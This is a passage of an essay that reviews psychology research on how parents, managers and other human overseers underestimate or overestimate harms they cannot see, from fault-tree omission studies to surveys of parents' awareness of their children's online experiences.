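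Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tried to separate these explanations. They varied the credibility of the cover story and separately observed which causes people generated and how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever a tree's designer could not remove that ambiguity. Trust in the diagram caused none of the neglect, although participants had clear ideas of what a credible diagram should look like.

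A later account, *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), attributes the problem to the layout of the question. It proposes that people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little towards what they believe. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too. The paper argues that availability and ambiguity cannot fully explain the pattern. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of related work, supports the effect but finds that it depends on context more than expected.

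Equal shares cannot be the whole explanation of the car experiment either. With four lines to fill in, an equal share is 25%. Someone who starts there and moves part of the way towards a belief of 40% should end up between the two, but the students gave "all other problems" 14% and 22.7%. Availability is the obvious candidate for what pushed their answers below 25%. Both processes probably operate, and they would need different remedies. Reminders would help people who forget, but if people divide their answers evenly among the lines on a form, an incident form with six boxes for playground injuries and one marked "online" will produce low estimates of online harm however good their memory is.

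Reminding people of risks by asking them to list many may reassure them instead. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who generated fewer reasons for a failure gave a larger share to "all other problems" than people who generated more. Those who generated more found it difficult, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that such problems were uncommon. People who knew little about the subject relied on how easy recall felt, while those who knew more relied on what they had recalled. So if a parent who rarely goes online is asked to list ten dangers of a chat app, the parent might get stuck after three and feel reassured. Giving the parent a list would probably be safer.

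### Looking for a lost hunter

The students had no personal stake in their judgments about the car. Search-and-rescue planners are closer to overseers, because somebody may die if they misjudge the places they are not searching. When a person goes missing in a forest, the planners mark out a search area, divide it into segments and assign each segment a probability. They also assign a probability to the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the area, which nobody is searching yet. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) reports that the most common reason for failing to find someone in reasonable time is that the person had left the search area and the planners were slow to extend it.

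Hill recruited 32 men with search-planning experience at a conference and showed them a map of an area where a fictional deer hunter had disappeared. On average, they put the chance that he had left the search area at 17%. Half of the planners then estimated the probability that he had left by each of five routes, and the other half estimated the probability that he was in each of five segments inside the area. Afterwards, those who had considered the routes raised their estimate of the chance that he had left from 19% to 22%, while those who had considered the segments lowered theirs from 16% to 14%.

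As a general explanation, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler propose in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description attracts more support. The judged probability of a possibility is its support divided by the combined support for it and its alternative. If "the hunter is inside the area" has a support of 8 and "the hunter is outside" has 2, the judged chance of "inside" is 80%. If naming the exits raises the support for "outside" to 3, that chance drops to 8 ÷ 11, or 73%, although nobody has learned anything new about the hunter.

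A shift of three points is small, and only 11 of the 32 planners changed their estimates in the predicted direction. The more experienced planners showed the effect more often (eight of 16, compared with three of the 16 others), though the difference could be chance. Since the hunter was fictional, there is no way to tell whose estimates were more accurate.

Listing hidden possibilities to correct the neglect can lead people to exaggerate the risk instead. Planners who put the chance that the hunter had left the area at 19% gave the five exits probabilities that added up to 72%. A committee that gives each unseen harm a modest probability and adds them up could easily overestimate the total risk in the same way.

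Still, a low starting figure can do harm, because it delays the decision to look elsewhere. Search planners update their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each unsuccessful search. Suppose a complete pass over the area has a 50% chance of finding the hunter if he is there. A planner who starts with a 17% probability that he is outside the area reaches 45% after two unsuccessful passes. One who starts with 5% needs four passes to reach about the same figure. An overseer who keeps inspecting the park because that is where trouble used to be may be similarly slow to look elsewhere.

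### Tornadoes, diabetes and the local paper

Fault trees show what happens when someone removes a possibility from view. In everyday life, people have no diagram and rely on cases they have met, heard about or read about. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied how well this works for 41 causes of death in the United States.

In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, compared pairs of causes of death and chose the more likely one in each. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the league members chose stroke. The students rated tornadoes as deadlier than asthma, which killed 20 times as many people.

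In another experiment, participants estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. The table shows a few of the answers from 39 people who knew that motor accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year. The last column gives the number of deaths that the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, reported on 184 days of 1975.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Typical estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
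|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 0 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |

The estimates mix two separate errors. In one, people guessed too high for rare causes of death and too low for common ones, with the switch at around 800 deaths a year. This error may have little to do with vivid memories. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that people start from a middling number and don't move far enough from it.

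Availability still affects people's estimates after allowing for their tendency to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Their estimates for homicide were about 2.1 times what they normally gave for a cause that common, and their estimates for diabetes were about a third. In general, people guessed high for sensational deaths and low for undramatic ones, particularly deaths from conditions that many people have and survive.

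News coverage followed the same pattern. The Eugene paper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. Slovic and colleagues report that a second newspaper, on the opposite coast, emphasized nearly the same causes of death. With actual death rates held constant, the correlation between people's estimates and the number of deaths reported was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. They caution that the influence could run in either direction, since editors may print what readers already find important. Botulism doesn't fit the newspaper theory well, because people greatly overestimated deaths from it even though the Eugene paper reported none in those 184 days.

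One result counts against a strong version of premise 2. Lichtenstein's team asked a new group whether anyone they knew had died of each cause. Those ratings correlated at 0.82 with the true death rates, while the direct estimates reached about 0.9, so people were evidently drawing on more than the deaths they had come across. But a high correlation was easy to reach, because the most common cause killed nearly a million times as many people as the rarest, and knowing that cancer kills more people than botulism is enough to produce one.

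Telling people about the bias did not help. The researchers warned one group that imaginable, memorable and well-publicised deaths tend to seem more common than they are, and its answers were no better than those of a group without the warning. They then showed other participants earlier answers, told them that each was badly wrong, and asked for improvements. When the researchers explained the bias, 53.8% of the new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52.4% when they did not.

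This seems to conflict with Enke's experiment, where a reminder helped. The difference may be that Enke's participants knew the selection rule, so once they remembered the hidden numbers, they could roughly estimate them. But someone who hears that newspapers neglect diabetes still doesn't know how many people die of it. Overseers usually can't work out the size of hidden harm either, so a general warning about it may do little for them unless it comes with an estimate.

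People also did not sense when they were wrong. Slovic and colleagues report that, in a further experiment, 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide.

### Sound reasoning from a filtered sample

Even someone with a perfect memory can make the same mistake. Slovic and colleagues give the example of bad drivers, who speed and tailgate but still complete trip after trip without an accident. These drivers remember their trips correctly, but they are wrong to treat them as good evidence of skill, because accidents are rare even for careless drivers.

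The psychologist Klaus Fiedler argues that people are often quite good at summarising the cases in front of them but poor at asking how those cases got there. Peter Juslin and colleagues make a similar point, describing people as naive intuitive statisticians who calculate sensibly from a sample but assume it represents the world. On this view, the error in premise 2 comes from leaving out a step that most situations don't require. For example, a cook can judge a soup from one spoonful without asking how that spoonful was selected.

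Feedback is selective when some outcomes are more likely than others to reach the person who must learn from them. Suppose each of 100 parents knows 20 other families with one child each. Each year, 10% of the children have a frightening encounter with a stranger. When the children spend their evenings in the park, half of these encounters come up in conversation among the parents. When the children spend their evenings on their phones instead, only 5% of the encounters do.

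chance of hearing of no case = (1 − harm rate × detection rate)^20

in the park: (1 − 0.1 × 0.5)^20 = 36%

on phones: (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)^20 = 90%

On average, 64 of the 100 parents hear of at least one case while the children use the park, and only about 10 do afterwards, although the same number of children are frightened. A parent who remembers every conversation and counts correctly will still conclude that things have improved, unless they realize that other families may also have stopped hearing about cases. Talking to other parents doesn't help much, because the 90 or so who have heard nothing will tend to reassure one another.

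Rarity produces a similar result even when nothing is hidden. If a harm affects 1 child in 100 and every case becomes known, about 82% of parents who judge by 20 families will hear of no cases. The other 18% will hear of at least one case in 20, which suggests a rate at least five times too high. The average of all the parents' impressions is exactly right, but most parents underestimate the risk while a minority greatly overestimate it.

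In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed how such small samples affect choices. Some participants read the odds of two gambles, while others learned about them by clicking buttons to draw outcomes, typically about 15 times in all. Compared with those who read the odds, those who drew outcomes chose as if rare outcomes mattered less. Part of the reason is that many of them had seen the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied, or not at all.

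With more experience, overseers are more likely to encounter rare harms, but experience doesn't correct for cases that never reach them. A head teacher who deals with 2,000 families could expect about 20 cases of a harm that affects 1 child in 100. If only 5% of cases reach the school, the head will hear of about one, and the large number of families may make that figure look trustworthy.

### From students to overseers

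The results reasonably support premise 2 as a claim about what people tend to do without help. The support is weaker for professionals. Mechanics moved more of the missing share than students did, knowledge of the subject reduced the bias in several studies, and half of the search planners who considered the exits one by one did not raise their estimate that the hunter had left. A safety team that handles abuse cases every day would probably do better than a parent, but would probably not correct fully for the bias.

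Overseers may do worse than the students in one respect, because they may not know about the harms they overlook. The students had only to remember the ignition system, which every driver has heard of. A parent who has never heard of a particular kind of online blackmail cannot be reminded of it, and a regulator may have no category for a harm that did not exist when it designed its forms.

Overseers can also lose sight of an activity suddenly or gradually. The loss was obvious when American schools closed in 2020. Neglect should be worse when an activity gradually moves onto phones over ten years, because there is no clear date when reporting stopped. This is an inference from the laboratory results, and the experiments did not test it.

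The largest complication is that overseers can still think about an activity they don't see. They draw examples from newspapers and television as well as from reports, and a single horrifying case of online abuse can reach millions of parents who know no affected child. The studies of death estimates suggest that these parents would overestimate the publicised harm, much as people in Oregon overestimated deaths from tornadoes, and underestimate duller harms such as lost sleep. Some people may also fear a hazard precisely because they can't see it. But such fear can fade. Slovic and colleagues note that sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline steadily as memories fade.

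Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for harms that are hidden and undramatic. For hidden harms that get heavy news coverage, the prediction is uncertain because it depends on whether the coverage offsets the missing reports or more than offsets them.

### An experiment on the setting alone

None of these experiments varied whether an activity took place in public or on a private screen, though an experiment that did would be fairly cheap to run. They show that people neglect missing branches and unpublicised deaths, and applying those findings to a parent's judgment of a phone is an argument by analogy.

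Researchers could have parents each follow a simulated neighbourhood of 200 children for a year. The simulation would have two versions, and in both, 20 children come to the same harm, such as an older stranger pressuring them for money. Some parents follow a version where the children spend their evenings in the park, and receive reports of 10 of the 20 cases. The others follow a version where the children spend those hours on their phones, and receive only 1 report. All the parents then estimate how many children came to harm, and are paid for accuracy.

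If parents gave lower estimates for the phones, premise 2 would have passed its most direct test. Equal estimates would mean parents had corrected for the lower detection rate, and higher estimates would mean they had overcorrected.

With only these two groups, however, the setting and the number of reports change together. The researchers would need two more groups, one for a park with 1 report and one for phones with 10. Comparing the park and the phones at the same number of reports would show how much the setting worries or reassures people. Comparing 1 report with 10 in the same setting would show how much the number of reports affects the estimates.

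What the parents know about detection would matter. Some groups could do practice rounds that end by revealing all the harms, so that parents learn what share normally reaches them in each setting. Any remaining error would be a failure to use what they had learned. Groups without practice would be more like real parents, who never see the full list. Another group could answer "How many cases did nobody report?" before giving a total, which would test a remedy with little extra work.

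A simulated neighbourhood can't reproduce a real parent's fear or reluctance to find out about harm. A youth organisation moving its clubs online could provide a more realistic test by switching branches over in random order. Every few months, researchers would ask branch leaders how many members had been bullied or threatened, and ask members the same question in an anonymous survey. If the leaders' estimates fell after the switch but the members' answers did not, an artificial laboratory setting could not easily explain the result.

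## When hidden hazards are feared more

Premise 2 predicts that overseers worry less about harms they cannot see. A common rule about risk is nearly the opposite. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, written for journalists, includes in its list of what makes people afraid the claim that "when the risk is invisible, the fear gets even worse". Local opposition to nuclear waste sites makes this rule plausible, but the research behind it supports a narrower claim.

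### Thirty hazards and nine scales

In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues studied why people accept some dangers calmly and resist others that kill fewer people. Their method, later called the psychometric paradigm, is to have people rate many hazards on many characteristics and look for patterns in the ratings. In their 1978 study, members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands rated 30 activities and technologies on nine scales. The scales covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether skill can prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

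Averaging the answers produces a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each characteristic. Some columns rise and fall together. Hazards that people rate as new, for instance, also tend to get high ratings for delayed and poorly understood effects. Factor analysis summarises such columns with a few underlying scores. With two factors, each entry in the table becomes

average rating ≈ a × dread + b × unknown + remainder

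Each hazard has a dread score and an unknown score, and each characteristic has an a and a b. A characteristic with a large b and an a near zero helps define the unknown factor and has little to do with dread.

In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) used this method to map 81 hazards rated on 18 characteristics. One axis, dread risk, combined lack of control, gut-level dread, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The other axis, unknown risk, was higher for hazards judged to be unobservable, new, slow to cause harm, and unknown to both science and the people exposed. Chemical technologies scored especially high on this second axis.

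"Not observable" is therefore part of how people see hazards, but it belongs to the unknown factor, which matters less for fear than dread does. Dread was the best predictor of how risky laypeople judged a hazard to be, how much they wanted the risk reduced, and how strictly they wanted it regulated. The two factors are uncorrelated, so a hazard's score on the unknown factor doesn't help predict its dread score. Microwave ovens and water fluoridation, for example, scored high on the unknown factor and low on dread.

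Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. One group rated the risk of dying from each of the 30 items, giving the least risky a 10 and scaling the rest to match. Nuclear power averaged 64 and X-rays 20, although the radiation from both is invisible. Food colouring, food preservatives and contraceptives shared the lowest average, 17. Handguns, which are highly visible, had the highest, 77. The nine scales did not include observability, so these comparisons are only suggestive, but they are hard to reconcile with a general fear of the invisible.

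The ranking of the hazards had barely changed since 1978, and the same two factors still explained it. Dread now had more influence and depended more on whether people saw a risk as involuntary and uncontrollable.

Slovic found that experts' risk ratings, unlike laypeople's, followed the expected number of deaths a year and had little to do with either factor. League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items and X-rays as 22nd, while experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays 7th. Laypeople therefore ranked one source of invisible radiation higher than the experts did and another lower.

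Professional overseers who judge risk by expected deaths depend on someone counting the deaths. For milder harms, the count usually consists of reports. If the detection rate falls, an expert who trusts the count could be misled more easily than a layperson who was already frightened. This is a guess, because Slovic's experts rated well-studied causes of death.

The psychometric results also describe groups better than individuals. They can help explain why a town fears one hazard more than another, but they are a weaker guide to what a particular parent will fear. Most of the studies average participants' answers before analysing them. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) points out that averaging hides disagreement between participants and inflates the apparent link between a hazard's characteristics and its judged risk.

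### Children left alone

Hazards differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show what causes the fear. An experiment can keep the hazard the same and change one thing. In *No Child Left Alone*, Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka (2016) report six such studies about a parent who leaves a child unattended, with 1,328 online participants in all.

In one scenario, a 10-month-old sleeps for 15 minutes in a cool car in a gym's underground garage. In another, an 8-year-old reads a book for 45 minutes in a coffee shop a block from home. Within each of the five scenarios, only the reason for the mother's absence varied. Either a car had hit her and briefly knocked her unconscious, or she had left on purpose to work, volunteer for a charity, relax or meet a lover. Participants rated the danger to the child from 1 to 10.

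Participants rated the danger to children left alone at 6.99 on average, and the most common rating was 10, according to UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016). They thought the child was safest when the mother was away because she was lying unconscious and in most danger when she was with her lover, with the other reasons for her absence in between.

Moral judgments followed the same order. GBH's *Why do we judge parents for putting kids at perceived but unreal* (2016) reports that, on a 10-point scale of wrongdoing, the mother who had been knocked unconscious scored just over 3 and the one meeting a lover scored nearly 8. Thomas and her co-authors conclude that people think leaving a child alone is dangerous partly because they think it is wrong. They argue that the ratings are backwards, because a parent who plans to be away, unlike one who is knocked unconscious,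 can leave the child a phone or go over the safety rules.

A mother who leaves a baby in a garage to meet a lover may be careless in other ways too, for instance about the car seat. Participants who reasoned like this would have had some grounds for a higher rating. Two variations on the experiment give some evidence, though not conclusive, about whether participants reasoned this way. When the researchers asked for a separate moral judgment, expecting people to express their disapproval there, the reason for the absence affected the danger ratings even more. When they asked participants to list what might actually happen to the child, the size of this effect did not change.

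The effect also appears with other risks, but it can be small. O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure*, had 841 Americans rate the chance of infection in situations such as being stuck in a lift for 25 minutes with five strangers. The man in the lift was going to help an elderly neighbour in one version and to buy cocaine in another. Across the situations, judged risk was about 0.1 standard deviations higher when the reason was bad rather than good, and about 0.15 higher when the exposure was intentional rather than accidental. Many ratings were close to the top of the scale, which may have limited the differences. The researchers acknowledge that participants might have imagined different neighbours for a cocaine user, and that such inferences are hard to separate from moral bias. Relihan, Thomas and Ditto (2019), in *What's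 Wrong Is Wrisky*, report four more studies in which people tended to confuse what they thought wrong with what they thought risky.

The studies show that disapproval can increase adults' fear for a child who is out of sight. They don't show that losing sight of a child makes adults more afraid, because every child in the scenarios was alone and there was no supervised child for comparison. Disapproval may not add to parents' fear when a 14-year-old is in a bedroom at nine in the evening, since most parents think that is where a 14-year-old should be.

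The danger ratings also can't show how much people exaggerate the risk, because a 7 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any number of injuries. Kyle Stanford told GBH that eight times as many children die in parking lots as in parked cars, but far more children presumably walk across parking lots than wait alone in cars. Showing that people fear the wrong hazard would require comparing harm rates, which depend on how much children are exposed to each.

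Experience with children did not seem to make people less alarmed. Mothers rated the situations as more dangerous than fathers did, and childless men gave the lowest ratings. Barbara Sarnecka had expected mothers to be the least alarmed group.

### Managers who couldn't see their staff

The spread of remote work moved many employees out of their managers' sight. In 2022 Microsoft, which sells software for remote work, surveyed 20,000 people in 11 countries. In the survey, 85% of leaders said the shift to hybrid work had made it hard to be confident that employees were being productive, while 87% of employees said they were productive. Among managers of hybrid teams, 49% said they struggled to trust employees to do their best work, compared with 36% of managers whose teams worked in person. The survey can't show who was right, since employees have a reason to call themselves productive.

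In 2024, Nicholas Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang reported in *Nature* on a later trial with a better measure. It involved 1,612 employees of a Chinese travel company, some of whom worked from home two days a week for six months while the others stayed in the office. Performance reviews over the next two years showed no difference between the groups. Before the trial, the 395 managers involved were mildly suspicious of hybrid work, expecting it to lower productivity by 2.6% on average. Afterwards, with results to look at, they thought it raised productivity by 1.0%.

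Managers become more suspicious when they lose sight of their staff, while parents become less worried when they lose sight of what a child is doing. One possible explanation is that they lose different kinds of evidence. In an office, a manager sees people typing and talking to clients and takes this as a sign that work is getting done. When the staff work from home, the manager no longer sees these signs. The parent of a child in the park relies mostly on other people to report trouble. When the child moves to the bedroom, those reports stop, but the parent is still reassured because the child is at home, quiet and unhurt.

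Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. If it is correct, a manager who never watched the staff work and judged them only by customer complaints should become more satisfied with them if they move somewhere customers cannot complain about them. The explanation would also fit the child in the parked car, since the reassuring presence of an adult is missing there.

### Hazards that nobody has mentioned

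In both the psychometric studies and the experiments on unattended children, the researchers also told participants which hazard to think about. Managers hardly need to be told that some people slack off at home. In the fault-tree experiments, by contrast, people neglected the causes that the researchers had left off the list.

Perhaps, then, hiding a harm has two opposite effects. Fewer people think of it, but those who do may find it more alarming. If people who never think of a harm in effect put its risk at zero, then

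average judged risk = share who think of the harm × risk as judged by those people

Suppose 8 out of 10 parents think of a certain harm when children spend their evenings in the park, and those 8 believe it affects 5 children in 100. If the other two count as zero, the average estimate is 4 in 100. The children then start spending their evenings on their phones, and only 2 of the 10 parents think of the harm, but those two believe it affects 10 children in 100. The average estimate falls by half, to 2 in 100, even though the parents who still think of the harm give an estimate twice as high. To keep the average at 4, those two would have to believe that the harm affects 20 children in 100.

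This would explain how both rules of thumb can seem true. Someone who interviews worried parents will conclude that hidden dangers terrify people, but if they ask a random sample what could go wrong, they will find that most don't mention the danger.

The account is a conjecture, and the historical cases test it only loosely. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency handled ethylene dibromide in 1984. Farmers used it to fumigate soil and grain, and it also entered the air from leaded petrol. Amid public concern about contaminated food and groundwater, the agency focused on those two routes, although it knew that petrol was a significant source of exposure. People therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water, but not from air. The chemical was equally invisible in all three, so the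 difference was whether anybody had drawn attention to it. However, the paper gives no figures for how worried people were about each route.

Indoor radon is harder to explain with this account. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. Kasperson and colleagues list it among the well-documented hazards that aroused little public interest. The account still holds if householders had barely heard of radon, since a hazard scientists have documented may never come to mind at home. But if householders had heard of it and were unconcerned, then knowing about a hidden hazard isn't enough to cause alarm.

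An experiment could separate the two effects. In the simulated neighbourhood proposed earlier, researchers would ask parents how many children came to a particular harm, and the question would remind parents of that harm. Researchers could first ask an open question, such as what might go wrong for these children, and then name the harm and ask for an estimate. If the account is right, parents who follow the phone version should mention the harm less often in their first answer than parents who follow the park version. Once researchers name the harm, the phone group should give higher estimates, provided both groups receive the same number of reports.

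### Home, control, blame and one terrible case

Radon may also have seemed harmless because it was in people's homes. Newness is one of the characteristics that make up unknown risk, so a familiar setting could make a hidden hazard less alarming. But unknown risk is the weaker predictor of fear, and the effect of a familiar setting is a conjecture, since none of the studies above compared the same hazard in a strange place and a familiar one.

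There is more evidence about control, since lack of control is part of dread and its contribution grew in the 2013 replication. But that evidence comes from comparing hazards, not from giving people control or taking it away. A parent who can knock on the bedroom door or confiscate the phone may feel in control of the activity, but has no control over what a stranger types. It is an open question whether parents mistake one kind of control for the other.

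The studies of unattended children and COVID-19 give direct experimental support for the role of blame, which the roles of familiar settings and feelings of control lack. Kasperson and colleagues also list the possibility of blaming a major participant among the factors that shape an accident's wider consequences. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which they expected to cause no deaths, the operator faced ruinous costs and the whole industry faced stricter rules. Radon comes out of the ground, so there is no operator to blame.

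The vignettes asked people to judge somebody else's conduct. The effect might reverse when the overseer would share the blame. A parent who bought the phone and allowed it in the bedroom has a motive to believe it is safe. This seems plausible, but the studies did not test it.

A single shocking case can also bring a hidden harm to mind. Ashley Thomas and her colleagues suggest that the fear of leaving children alone began this way. In their account, news of rare abductions made the danger seem greater, and people came to disapprove of leaving children alone. That disapproval raised their estimates of the danger, which led to more disapproval. The experiments tested only whether disapproval raises judged danger. The rest of the loop is a hypothesis about American history, and Thomas notes a difficulty for it: Norwegian parents leave babies in prams outside shops, although they presumably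 see similar news.

### Premise 2 with its conditions

The evidence on hidden hazards calls for a narrower version of premise 2:

*Overseers' judgments follow observed harm, and correct too little for a lower detection rate, when they judge the activity mainly by reports of harm, when nothing has brought the hidden harm to their attention, and when they see the new setting as familiar, under control and no cause for blame.*

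The condition about attention has the best support, from the fault-tree experiments. Experiments also support the condition about blame, at least for judgments of other people. The roles of a familiar setting, a feeling of control and the kind of evidence the overseer relies on are still conjecture.

If these conditions don't hold, the error can go in either direction. Few of them hold when a 9-year-old plays alone in a public park, and many adults will probably overestimate the danger. Nearly all of them hold when a 14-year-old is messaging from the bedroom and the parent has never heard of sexual blackmail. This can be true even if the parent worries about the internet in general but doesn't connect that worry to anything they think their own child does.

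## What parents believe about streets, screens and their own child

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist and the author of *The Anxious Generation*, argues that adults protect children too much in the physical world and too little online. If he is right, many parents are frightened for a 9-year-old in the park and too relaxed about a 14-year-old messaging from the bedroom. His argument combines claims about what parents allow, what they believe and how much harm phones do. The evidence for these claims differs in kind and quality.

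### Supervised outdoors, free online

In *What Kids Told Us About How to Get Them Off Their Phones* (The Atlantic, 2025), Haidt, Lenore Skenazy and Zach Rausch argue that since the 1980s American parents have grown steadily more afraid of leaving children unsupervised. In their account, organised sport and lessons replaced free play, but children still had more spare hours than adults could supervise. They spent those hours on devices because that was the one place they could meet friends without an adult hovering.

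Much of the evidence comes from a March 2025 survey of 522 American children aged 8 to 12, summarised in The Harris Poll's *What Children Are Saying About Phones Freedom and Friendship*. Of these children, 62% had never walked or cycled to a shop, park or school without an adult, 56% had never talked with a neighbour without their parents, and 45% had never gone down a different aisle from their parents in a shop. Online, 23% had talked or exchanged messages with strangers, 27% had posted pictures or videos of themselves, and 9% said someone had contacted them in a way that made them uncomfortable. Asked to choose among three ways to spend time with friends, 45% chose play that no adult had organised, 30% an organised activity and 25% going online.

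The poll supports the claim about what parents allow, but it is weaker evidence that restrictions outdoors push children towards strangers online. City children were the most restricted in shops (56% had never been in a separate aisle) and the most likely to have talked with strangers online (28%). But country children were the least restricted (37%), and 25% of them had talked with strangers online, compared with 17% in the suburbs. These differences may be due to chance, since splitting 522 children three ways leaves small groups. Whether a child has been in a separate supermarket aisle is also a crude measure of freedom.

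What parents allow also doesn't show what they believe, since a parent may keep a child off the street because of traffic or because the neighbours would disapprove. Another Harris survey asked parents directly what would happen if two 10-year-olds played in a local park without adults. According to The Atlantic, 60% thought the children would likely get injured and half thought they would likely get abducted.

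Haidt and his co-authors compare this with an estimate by Warwick Cairns, who wrote a popular book called *How to Live Dangerously*. Cairns calculates that an American child would have to be outside unsupervised for 750,000 years, on average, before a stranger snatched them. If that means continuous time, it is about 6.6 billion hours, so a child's risk during a three-hour afternoon outside is about 1 in 2.2 billion. The essay doesn't explain how Cairns reached his figure, which must depend on what counts as an abduction. But even if the risk were a thousand times higher, it would still be about 1 in 2.2 million.

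The half of parents who gave this answer probably did not all mean it literally, since a town where abduction was likely on any given afternoon would lose children every day. Some were probably expressing disapproval, as people seemed to do when they rated the danger to unattended children in the experiments by Thomas and her colleagues. The answer about injury is easier to defend, because a scraped knee is an injury. Even so, many parents evidently overestimate the danger from strangers in parks.

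The essay reports no matching question about two 10-year-olds alone with a tablet, so the Harris surveys can support the idea that parents overestimate danger outdoors, but not that they underestimate it online.

### The dispute about mental health

Haidt's critics mostly object to a different claim, that phones and social media have caused a large rise in anxiety and depression. The psychologist Candice Odgers, who reviewed his book for *Nature* in 2024, argued that researchers had looked for large effects and found small, mixed or no associations, and that young people who are already distressed may use social media more. EU Kids Online, a European research network, describes 15 Czech studies over six years, which found that the effects of digital technology on adolescents depend on the individual, the activity and the aspect of wellbeing measured.

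The critics have a good case against a single large effect on everyone. The essay in The Atlantic notes that anxiety and depression rose as children's independence shrank, but many other things changed in the same decades. Much can still go wrong online. EU Kids Online (2026), a survey of 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries, found that 23% had been upset or bothered by something online in the past month, up from 7% in 2020. Being upset is much less serious than being depressed, and children may have become more willing to report it, but the increase is large.

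Resolving this argument would not settle what parents perceive. Even if phones have no average effect on depression, a parent can wrongly believe that nobody has asked their daughter for naked pictures. If Haidt is right about every harm, parents might still know about all of them and allow the phone because every other child in the class has one.

### Worried about the internet, confident about the child

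Many parents worry about their children going online. *Balancing risk and reward* (Burton, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, of 3,454 children aged 10 to 17 and a parent of each. eSafety asked half of the parents to describe in their own words how they felt about their child going online, and 56% of those parents gave a negative answer, mostly worry. This finding is evidence against the claim that parents simply think screens are safe.

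A parent can believe that the internet is dangerous for children without believing that it will harm their own child, and can expect it to harm their child at some point without believing that it already has. Similarly, many drivers think other people drive dangerously but don't expect to crash on the way home.

Parents' beliefs about the general danger seem to have several sources besides their own child's experience. *Connected and Concerned*, boyd and Hargittai's study of American parents, found that concern about strangers, pornography and bullying online varied with race and ethnicity, income, political ideology and whether the family lived in a city. Concern may also rise with experience of such risks, but boyd and Hargittai warn that parents and lawmakers often introduce restrictions without much thought for the difference between concern and harm. Parents may also be worried about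 the wrong thing. In figures from the Australian Government (2022), the bad experience parents reported most often was exposure to sexual content, while children most often reported being called offensive names.

The 56% in the eSafety survey isn't clearly a judgment about general danger, because parents were asked about their own child. But they were asked how they felt, and someone can worry a lot about an event they think unlikely. Parents were more hopeful in other answers. While 58% found it challenging to help their child stay safe online, 46% were confident that their child could look after themself. About 21% of all parents, or 37% of those who found it challenging, gave both answers. By subtraction, about 58% of the remaining parents were confident, so parents who found it challenging were less likely to be confident.

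One parent explained that their 17-year-old daughter was a smart girl whom nobody could coerce. Burton and colleagues suggest that such answers may reflect a belief that only careless or badly behaved children come to harm online, though this parent may also have judged the daughter correctly.

It is hard to show that parents are too optimistic about their own child. In the largest survey on this question, Livingstone, Haddon and colleagues interviewed 25,142 children aged 9 to 16, and one parent of each, in 25 European countries in 2010 (*Risks and safety on the internet*, 2011). Of the parents, 73% said their child was not very likely, or not at all likely, to encounter anything upsetting online in the next six months. Only 12% of the children said that something online had bothered them, so "not likely" was the right answer for most families. The share of parents who didn't give that answer,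 27%, was more than twice the share of children who had been bothered.

The same answer would be harder to defend now. If 23% of children are upset in any one month, at least 23% will be upset over six months. The share would be 79% if each month's upset children were a new random sample (1 − 0.77^6). The true figure is presumably in between, because the same children tend to run into trouble repeatedly.

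A better test would be to ask each parent to estimate both the chance that an average child of that age will come to harm in the next year and the chance that their own child will. In a representative sample, the two estimates should have about the same average. If nearly all parents rated their own child's risk as lower than average, many of them would have to be wrong, though the survey couldn't show which ones.

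Whether something has already happened is easier to check, because researchers can ask the child.

### Two ways to calculate what parents miss

In a matched survey, a parent and child separately answer much the same questions about the child. The simplest measure of the gap between their answers is the share of children who say yes minus the share of parents who do. Pacheco and Melhuish used this measure in *Parental awareness of children's experiences of online risks and harm*, for a 2018 survey of 2,061 pairs in New Zealand by Netsafe, an online safety organisation. In the survey, 25% of children said something online had bothered or upset them in the past year, and 19% of parents said they knew of something online that had bothered or upset their child. Netsafe's chief executive told the NZ Herald that this gap of 6 percentage points was "not shockingly wide".

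However, those 6 points don't reveal how many upset children had a parent who didn't know. The parents who said yes need not be the parents of the children who said yes. In 100 families, all of the following patterns produce the same 25% and 19%:

| How the answers might pair up | Both say yes | Only the child says yes | Only the parent says yes | Upset children whose parent missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
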